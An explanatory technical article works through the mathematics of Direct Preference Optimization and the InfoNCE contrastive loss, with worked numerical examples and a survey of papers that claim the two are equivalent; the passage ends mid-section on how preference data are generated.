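# DPO and the InfoNCE loss: what their equivalence does and does not establish

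## What are the DPO loss and the InfoNCE loss?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which response a judge preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to predict human preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. InfoNCE comes from a different area of machine learning. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) used it in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* to learn features from unlabelled sound, images and text, by training a network to pick the true continuation of a signal from a set of candidates.

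Both losses are cross-entropies: each is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. They are similar enough that *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a DPO-style loss with several rejected responses mathematically equivalent to InfoNCE. The paper then justifies the extra responses by a bound on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

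DPO is still in use. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, lists it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a usual part of post-training (the training that follows the initial pass over raw text). However, in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls it "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model".

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

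A preference pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$ consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the standard recipe, a language model that has had some supervised fine-tuning writes two responses to a prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, one of the datasets on which Rafailov and colleagues trained, contains 170,000 dialogues that each end in such a pair. According to Lambert, most modern DPO runs instead use preferences from a strong language model.

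Learning from choices takes some assumption about how people make them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward $r(x, y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one response a function of the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

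Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Under this model, judges sometimes disagree, most often about responses of similar quality. A small human study by Rafailov and colleagues fits this pattern. Raters agreed 65% of the time on summaries from two systems that were close in quality, and 87% when one system was plainly worse.

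The assumption is still substantial, because a single score per response rules out cycles in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, and the amount added can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt $x$, and prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether all the responses were good or all of them were bad.

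### The objective behind RLHF

RLHF starts by fitting a reward model to the pairs, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, or policy, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The left-hand term is the expected reward. The other is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. A fitted reward model is reliable only near the kind of text on which it learned, so a policy with no leash can drift to places where a high predicted reward means nothing. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift.

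The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If $P$ describes a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten and $Q$ describes a fair coin, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.368$. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and a logarithm to base 2 gives it in bits, here 0.531. One bit is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. Swapping the coins changes the result to 0.511 nats, so the order of the distributions matters, and the KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

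The objective has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to find. Write the KL term as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$, and divide everything by $-\beta$. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't, because it does not sum to 1, but dividing it by its own sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function,

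$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and after the repair the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence from $\pi$ to the normalised distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the best policy is the one that brings the divergence to zero:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference policy, multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale. Here is a prompt with just three possible responses, with $\beta = 1$:

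| Response | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | −0.768 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 0.232 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 1.232 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 2.154$. Response C has the highest reward, but B ends up the most likely because the reference policy gave it three times the probability of C. The last column, which is the useful one for DPO, contains the rewards 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by $\log Z = 0.768$.

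### From the objective to the DPO loss

Computing $Z(x)$ is trivial with three responses but infeasible with a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. DPO avoids computing it. Lambert's derivation has four steps, and the first is the solution for $\pi^*$ above.

The next is to turn that solution around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

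$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so that anyone who knows the optimal policy knows the reward too, up to a term that is the same for every response to the prompt.

Step three puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Each exponential now carries a factor $e^{\beta \log Z(x)} = Z(x)^\beta$, once in the numerator and twice in the denominator:

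$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{Z(x)^\beta\, e^{\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}}}{Z(x)^\beta\, e^{\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}} + Z(x)^\beta\, e^{\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}}}$$

The partition function cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. In the table, the chance that C beats B is $\sigma(1.232 - 0.232) = \sigma(1) = 0.73$, the same value that the rewards 2 and 1 give directly. If the responses answered different prompts, two different partition functions would remain in the formula.

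Last, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose its parameters $\theta$ so as to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Let $h(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the log-ratio, which is positive when training has made a response more likely and negative when it has made it less likely. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(x,y_w) - \beta\, h(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

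This is the loss used to fit a reward model in RLHF, with $\beta h$ in place of the reward, so Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta h$ the implicit reward. They also prove that, under mild conditions, this substitution loses no generality, because every class of equivalent reward functions contains one member of this form.

A developer computes the loss on a pair from four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models. At the start of training the models are identical, so every $h$ is zero and every pair has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose later $h(x,y_w) = 2$ and $h(x,y_l) = -3$, so the preferred response has become about 7 times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected one about one-twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474.

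The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, weighting each pair by $\sigma(\beta h(x,y_l) - \beta h(x,y_w))$. This weight starts at one half. As the margin in the implicit reward grows, the weight approaches zero for pairs ranked correctly and one for pairs ranked incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

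The cancellation of $Z(x)$ is pure algebra and holds for any reward and any reference policy. To interpret the trained model as the solution of the RLHF objective, we must also assume that judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that there are enough comparisons to determine the rewards, and that the network is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$. The standard recipe also samples both responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but in practice developers often reuse public datasets of responses generated by other models. When the model that generated the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend reducing this mismatch by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

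DPO did well in the original paper's tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 compared machine summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, it preferred the DPO model's summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained on the same preferences with standard reinforcement learning.

### InfoNCE and the search for the positive

Van den Oord and colleagues devised InfoNCE for contrastive predictive coding, a method unrelated to preferences. They wanted to learn the slowly changing, meaningful content of a signal, such as the speech sound or the speaker, without using capacity on every detail of the waveform. Recognising the true future of a recording among false candidates takes much less computation than predicting the raw future, which mostly means modelling noise.

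Their speech experiment shows the mechanics. An encoder network turns the recording into one feature vector for every 10 milliseconds of sound. A recurrent network reads the vectors up to the present moment and condenses them into a context $c$. The task is then to identify the feature vector that really occurs some steps later, up to 12 steps (120 milliseconds) ahead. The candidates are that vector, the positive, and a number of vectors from elsewhere in the training batch, the negatives. For each candidate $x_j$ the system computes a positive score $f(x_j, c)$, and normalises the scores into probabilities. With $K$ candidates, of which $x^+$ is the positive, the loss is

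$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(x^+, c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} f(x_j, c)}\right]$$

If $f = e^s$ for some real-valued score $s$, the fraction is a softmax, the standard way of turning scores into probabilities. The function that computes the scores is called the critic. Many later versions divide $s$ by a temperature $\tau$ before exponentiating, including the general form in *Contrastive Representation Learning*, a review of the field by Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020). The review also defines $K$ differently, counting only the negatives, so its classifier chooses among $K+1$ candidates.

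In InfoNCE, the positive is sampled from $p(x\mid c)$, the distribution of future vectors given the context, and each of the $K-1$ negatives is sampled from $p(x)$, the distribution of vectors regardless of context. The sampling determines which candidate is the positive, so nobody has to label it. In a preference pair, by contrast, both responses were written for the same prompt, and a judge decides which one is preferred.

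The sampling rule determines what the scores learn. Suppose candidate $i$ is the positive. The probability of seeing this particular set of candidates is then $p(x_i\mid c)$ times the product of $p(x_l)$ over all the others. Every position is equally likely to hold the positive beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives, after division by the product of all the $p(x_l)$,

$$P(i \text{ is the positive}) = \frac{p(x_i\mid c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(x_j\mid c)/p(x_j)}$$

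No classifier can do better than this. Comparing it with the loss shows that the best score $f(x,c)$ is proportional to the density ratio $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$, which measures how much more likely a candidate is given the context than without it. The denominator is $p(x)$ because the negatives were drawn from $p(x)$. If they were drawn from another distribution, that distribution would be the denominator instead.

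This is visible in the experiments as well. On a 100-hour set of recordings by 251 speakers, a linear classifier using features learned with negatives from a mix of speakers identified the correct speech sound 64.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for a standard set of hand-designed audio features and 74.6% for a network trained end to end on the labels. When van den Oord and colleagues kept the mix of speakers but took no negatives from the same recording, accuracy fell to 57.3%. With negatives from other recordings by the same speaker, it was 64.6%. The likely reason is that a network can reject negatives from other speakers by their voices alone, without using what is being said.

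### Mutual information

The density ratio leads straight to the quantity for which InfoNCE is best known. The mutual information between $x$ and $c$ is the average logarithm of that ratio over pairs that really occur together:

$$I(x;c) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\left[\log \frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right]$$

The mutual information between $x$ and $c$ is the KL divergence between their joint distribution $p(x,c)$ and the product $p(x)\,p(c)$, which would be the joint distribution if they were independent. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity computed with a third variable held fixed, then averaged over that variable. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses the conditional mutual information between a response and a vector of preferences, given the prompt.

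Let $c$ be the toss of a fair coin, and let $x$ be a second coin rigged to match $c$ 90% of the time. The second coin looks fair to someone who has not seen $c$, but to someone who has, it is the bent coin from before, with a 90% chance of landing one way. The density ratio is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for a match and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for a mismatch, so the mutual information is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.368$ nats, or 0.531 bits. This equals the KL divergence between the bent coin and the fair one, because mutual information is the average divergence between what one believes about $x$ after seeing $c$ and what one believed before. The mutual information would be 1 bit if $x$ always matched $c$, and 0 if the two coins were unrelated.

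In an InfoNCE example with these coins and $K = 2$, the context is heads, and one candidate comes from the rigged coin and the other from a fair coin. If one shows heads and the other tails, the best classifier gives heads a probability of $1.8/(1.8+0.2) = 0.9$ of being the positive. If both show the same face, it gives each a probability of 0.5. Its average loss over all cases is 0.509 nats, compared with $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for blind guessing. Van den Oord and colleagues offer the difference, $\log K - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}}$, as a lower bound on the mutual information.

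## How is the DPO loss rewritten as an InfoNCE loss?

The rewriting takes one identity about the logistic function. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\sigma(a-b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}} = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b}$$

where the last step multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^a$. A logistic function of a difference is therefore the same thing as a softmax over two scores. The two ways of writing the Bradley–Terry model are equal for this reason.

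Now take the DPO loss and set $a = \beta h(x,y_w)$ and $b = \beta h(x,y_l)$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} &= -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta h(x,y_w) - \beta h(x,y_l)\big)\Big] \\
&= -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\beta h(x,y_w)}}{e^{\beta h(x,y_w)} + e^{\beta h(x,y_l)}}\right] \\
&= -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{h(x,y_w)/\tau}}{e^{h(x,y_w)/\tau} + e^{h(x,y_l)/\tau}}\right], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\beta}
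\end{aligned}$$

The last line has the form of InfoNCE with $K = 2$ candidates, the log-ratio $h$ as the score and $1/\beta$ as the temperature. The derivation is exact and requires no assumption about where the responses came from. The two expressions and their gradients are equal on every preference pair.

As a check, suppose training has made the preferred response about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and the rejected response about 0.14 times as likely. The log-ratios are then $+1$ and $-2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO form gives $\sigma(0.1 + 0.2) = \sigma(0.3) = 0.574$. In the InfoNCE form, the temperature is 10, so the scaled scores are $0.1$ and $-0.2$. Their exponentials are 1.105 and 0.819, which give $1.105/(1.105+0.819) = 0.574$. Both forms therefore give a loss of 0.554 nats.

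The derivation doesn't use the definition of $h$, so any loss of the form $-\log\sigma(\text{score} - \text{score})$ is InfoNCE with two candidates in this sense. This includes the loss for fitting an ordinary reward model in RLHF, even though that loss involves no policy or reference model. DPO is distinguished by its choice of score, but the identity holds whether or not that choice is a good one.

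### Which parts correspond

The letter $x$ means a candidate in the usual InfoNCE formula and the prompt in DPO, so the table uses words instead.

| Role | InfoNCE in representation learning | DPO | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The signal so far, or an anchor image or sentence | The prompt | Direct |
| Positive | A sample that really occurs with the context | The response that a judge preferred | Same place in the formula, but a judge picks it |
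| Negative | A sample drawn without regard to the context | A rejected response to the same prompt | Formal only |
| Score | Usually the similarity of two embeddings | The log-ratio of two language models | Formal only |
| Temperature | $\tau$ | $1/\beta$ | Exact, once the log-ratio is the score |

The mismatch in the negatives is the more serious of the two. *UDUC* (2024), a paper on robust control, follows the usual InfoNCE recipe and draws negatives independently of the context. If the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the positive is "Canberra", a negative drawn this way would be a response to an unrelated prompt, perhaps a flatbread recipe. The rejected response in a preference pair is more likely to be "Sydney". A model can reject the recipe because it is off-topic, but rejecting "Sydney" requires knowledge of the answer. The source of the negatives therefore changes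 what a model learns, as it did in van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiments.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) encountered this difference in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, where they built preference pairs for a model that answers questions about images, without paying anyone to label them. They gave the model an image and a distorted copy, asked the same question about both, and treated the answer to the clean image as preferred and the answer to the distorted one as rejected. After they discarded identical answers and ran DPO on about 8,000 pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, rose from 30.5 to 37.2. The distorted copy supplied the negative here, whereas in contrastive learning on images it normally supplies the *positive*, because the network should give both versions the same embedding, and the negatives come from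 other images. Zhu and colleagues compared the two losses, called them "quite similar", and identified the definition of negative samples as the main difference.

The scores are also computed differently. *SemPA* (2026), which uses preference training to improve sentence embeddings, explains that contrastive learning encodes texts and compares the resulting vectors, while DPO takes the log-ratio of a policy to a reference model. To compute $h$, a developer adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens under each model and subtracts the reference model's total from the policy's. No step compares an embedding of the prompt with an embedding of the response. The log-ratio also has a constraint that similarities don't. Since $\pi_\theta$ is a probability distribution, $e^{h}$ must average exactly 1 over responses drawn from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so training cannot raise $h$ for every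 response to a prompt at once.

### One preferred response and several rejected ones

InfoNCE normally has many negatives, and DPO has one. The Plackett–Luce model closes this gap. It extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks a favourite from all $K$ responses, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks the next favourite from those that are left, and so on:

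$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With $K = 2$, this is Bradley–Terry again. In an appendix to the original paper, Rafailov and colleagues derived a DPO loss for complete rankings, in which the partition function cancels as before. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that this loss splits a ranking of $N$ responses into $N-1$ classification problems, each with one correct answer. For example, a ranking of four responses gives problems with four, three and two candidates. The second-place response is a negative in the first problem and the positive in the second.

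Often the judge names only a winner and leaves the losers unranked. In that case only the first factor of the product remains, and with $n$ rejected responses the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\beta h(x,y_w)}}{e^{\beta h(x,y_w)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta h(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

which has the form of InfoNCE with $K = n+1$. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) derived this loss for recommender systems, where one preferred item stands against several dispreferred ones. Hong and colleagues arrived at the same formula for responses to instructions with many constraints. They pair one response that satisfies all the constraints with several that ignore or violate some of them.

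The reduction to ordinary DPO is easiest to see in the form that *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses, which goes back from the softmax to the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta h(x,y_i) - \beta h(x,y_w)}\right)\right]$$

With one rejected response, the logarithm undoes the exponential and the DPO loss is what remains.

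We can extend the numerical example by keeping the log-ratios $+1$ for the preferred response and $-2$ for the rejected one, and adding two more rejected responses with log-ratios $0$ and $-1$. The four exponentials are 1.105, 0.819, 1.000 and 0.905. The preferred response now has probability $1.105/3.829 = 0.289$, and the loss is 1.243 nats. This is more than double the loss on the pair, although the model is no worse. An untrained model would have a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ here and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ on a pair, so losses with different numbers of candidates are not directly comparable.

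The gradient works as it does for a pair, except that it now lowers the log-probability of every rejected response, as the recommendation paper also notes. Leaving out the common factor $\beta$, the weight on raising the winner's log-probability in the example is $1 - 0.289 = 0.711$. The weights on lowering the rejected responses' log-probabilities are their own softmax probabilities, 0.214, 0.261 and 0.236. The largest goes to the response with log-ratio $0$, which is currently the closest to the winner's. Splitting the same data into three pairs and adding up their DPO losses would give a different objective, with a value of 1.797 nats here, and each pair's weight would depend on that pair alone.

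### From InfoNCE to DPO through graded rewards

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, went the other way, from InfoNCE to DPO. They were trying to handle data with more detail than DPO can use. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, has about 64,000 instructions with four responses each, and GPT-4 rated every response from 0 to 10. To run DPO on it, the developers of the chat model Zephyr paired the top-rated response with a random one of the other three, which discards two responses per instruction and all the ratings.

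Chen and colleagues set up a guessing game. Someone draws one response from the ideal policy $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, draws $K-1$ responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and shuffles them. The player sees the rewards and has to say which response came from $\pi^*$. The constant $\alpha$, the reward temperature, is the coefficient on the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. This is the sampling scheme of InfoNCE with $\pi^*$ in place of the distribution given the context and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of the distribution without it, so Bayes' rule again gives a ratio of density ratios. Each density ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ equals $e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ cancels:

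$$P(y_i \text{ came from } \pi^*) = \frac{\exp(r_i/\alpha)}{\exp(r_1/\alpha) + \dots + \exp(r_K/\alpha)}$$

where $r_i$ stands for $r(x,y_i)$. (The main text of the paper omits the $1/\alpha$ here. The proof in its appendix has it.)

The game is hypothetical, since nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ before training has found it. Chen and colleagues get round this by importance weighting: they let all $K$ candidates come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and weight each by its density ratio. They then estimate $Z(x)$ from the $K$ candidates themselves. The result is a loss that they call InfoNCA, where the A stands for alignment:

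$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \underbrace{\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_j/\alpha}}}_{\text{soft label}} \; \log \underbrace{\frac{e^{\beta h(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\beta h(x,y_j)}}}_{\text{model's prediction}}$$

A soft label divides the weight for being the right answer among all the candidates, in proportion to how likely each is to have come from $\pi^*$. Chen and colleagues also prove that the exact objective, before they estimate $Z(x)$, has the ideal policy as its optimum. UltraFeedback does not fit the derivation exactly, because its responses come from various language models rather than from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

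The loss reduces to DPO when $K = 2$ and $\alpha$ approaches zero. The soft label of the higher-rated response then goes to 1 and the other goes to 0, which leaves $-\log\sigma(\beta h(x,y_w) - \beta h(x,y_l))$. For example, suppose two responses are rated 8 and 7, with log-ratios $+1$ and $-2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ as before. At $\alpha = 1$, the soft labels are 0.731 and 0.269, and the loss is $0.731 \times 0.554 + 0.269 \times 0.854 = 0.635$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the first label is 0.99995 and the loss is already 0.554, the DPO value. Chen and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.01$ by default in their experiments. If the ratings enter the loss on their original scale, a one-point gap then gives the lower-rated response a label of about $e^{-100}$, so in practice the default gives the DPO loss.

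This makes DPO look like an extreme case of InfoNCA, but it is one only when the labels are deterministic, as they are when a script always marks the higher-rated response as the winner. Human judges are noisy. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with rewards $r/\alpha$ and so prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p = \sigma((r_1 - r_2)/\alpha)$. The DPO loss on the recorded pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h_1 - \beta h_2)$ with probability $p$ and $-\log\sigma(\beta h_2 - \beta h_1)$ otherwise, where $h_i$ stands for $h(x,y_i)$. On average it is

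$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(\beta h_1 - \beta h_2) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\sigma(\beta h_2 - \beta h_1)$$

and since $p$ is exactly the soft label of $y_1$, this is the InfoNCA loss for two responses, at any $\alpha$. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, the judge would prefer the response rated 8 in 73% of comparisons, and the DPO loss would average 0.635 nats over many of them. No limit is necessary. The practical difference is that a soft label gives the average directly, while each recorded judgement is a single noisy draw.

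*COS-DPO* (2024) avoids the limit in another way, by starting from ListNet, a 2007 learning-to-rank loss that also compares normalised labels with a softmax over scores. When the winner has a label of 1 and the loser 0, and the labels are normalised by dividing by their sum, ListNet is exactly the DPO loss. Normalising the labels with a softmax instead would give 0.731 and 0.269, and the result would not be DPO on that pair.

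### Who stated the link, and what they claimed for it

The idea dates back at least to *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which appeared about five months after Rafailov and colleagues' DPO paper. The method learns a policy from preferences between segments of behaviour. The paper describes its loss as a case of noise contrastive estimation, a technique that fits a model by training it to tell data from noise, and shows that the loss becomes InfoNCE with ranking data and the Plackett–Luce model. The score is a discounted sum of the policy's log-probabilities along a segment. The motivation was scale, since contrastive losses had worked on very large datasets and a contrastive way of learning from preferences might too.

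Chen and colleagues connected DPO to InfoNCE in February 2024 and presented this as closing a theoretical gap between preference training and contrastive learning. Two months later, Zhu and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their method could "probably" be viewed as contrastive learning with one negative sample, and suggested adding more negatives as future work.

Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) made a larger claim in *InfoPO*, that DPO maximises the mutual information between a response and a label that marks it as preferred or rejected, given the prompt. They bounded this mutual information with InfoNCE, chose $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the critic, and obtained what they call "exactly the same objective" as DPO. A month later, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) said in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* that earlier comparisons of DPO with contrastive learning lacked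 a formal theoretical foundation. The foundation they offered uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound, a different lower bound on mutual information, instead of InfoNCE. Their criticism applies to the information-theoretic reading, which needs assumptions about how the positives and negatives were sampled. It cannot apply to the rewriting itself, which is complete in three lines.

Wu and colleagues (2025) instead used a broader contrastive framework that includes both DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that rates each sampled answer against others to the same prompt. *ReNCE* (2026) objects that this framework is "broadly permissive" because it includes any method that pushes a model's weights in opposite directions for good and bad outcomes. The objection seems right to me with respect to the word "contrastive", and a milder version applies to the sigmoid–softmax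 identity, which holds for every pairwise logistic loss.

*SemPA*, also from January 2026, treats contrastive learning and DPO as two cases of the Plackett–Luce model in which only the top choice counts, and uses this to explain why DPO can improve a model's sentence embeddings. The shared formula is weak support for that explanation, because DPO's score doesn't include embedding similarity. DPO can only improve the embeddings indirectly, by changing the weights that the policy uses to predict text, so whether the embeddings improve has to be measured.

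By July 2026, researchers were building on the mutual-information reading. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* repeats the construction in *InfoPO*, with InfoNCE as a lower bound that simplifies to a pairwise loss on preference data. Hong and colleagues derive their equivalence by substituting the log-ratio for the similarity in InfoNCE and $\beta$ for the inverse of the temperature. They take the loss to bound the mutual information between instructions and the responses that correctly satisfy them.

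## Which reward does the contrastive score recover?

The DPO loss equals a two-candidate InfoNCE loss on any dataset, but the score that minimises it depends on how the positives and negatives were chosen and paired. This score, called the optimal critic, has the lowest expected loss given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Two datasets can contain the same preferred and rejected responses in the same proportions and still have different optimal critics if they pair the responses differently.

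### Independent positives and negatives

Suppose that the positive for a prompt comes from a distribution $p_+(y\mid x)$ and each negative comes independently from another distribution, $p_-(y\mid x)$. Van den Oord and colleagues' sampling scheme is one case of this, and the same argument from Bayes' rule gives the best score:

$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)} + C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ can be any function of the prompt, because it cancels in the softmax. The number of negatives does not affect the answer.

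This formula has no term for quality. If a developer always takes the preferred response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, without anyone comparing the two responses, the best score is the log-likelihood ratio of the two models. It rewards whatever distinguishes them, which may be better reasoning but may also be longer answers or more bullet points. The same applies to Zhu and colleagues' visual pairs, where the best score measures how much more likely an answer is given the clean image than given the distorted one.

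DPO uses $\beta h$ as the score, and setting $\beta h = s^*$ gives the policy that minimises the loss:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With negatives from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta = 1$, this is $p_+$ itself, so training just imitates the positives.

A reward comes out of this scheme if it goes in through the choice of $p_+$. In the guessing game behind InfoNCA, Chen and colleagues used $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\alpha}$ as $p_+$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as $p_-$, so the best score is

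$$s^*(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha} + C(x)$$

with $-\log Z(x)$ absorbed into the constant. Their theorem covers any number of candidates from two up and any positive $\alpha$, and it assumes unlimited model capacity. It also says that the optimal policy is $\pi^*$, but for a policy defined by $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{s}$, without a $\beta$. The loss that they train with sets $s = \beta h$, and by our calculation its optimum is $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$, which equals $\pi^*$ only when $\beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, training aims at the RLHF solution with a KL coefficient of 0.1. The score recovers the same reward in both cases, but the policy follows it ten times as strongly.

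### Two draws and then a label

Preference data are usually generated in a different order. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), two responses are drawn from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model then picks one. The winner and the loser of a comparison are therefore dependent. If the loser has a high reward, the winner probably has an even higher one.

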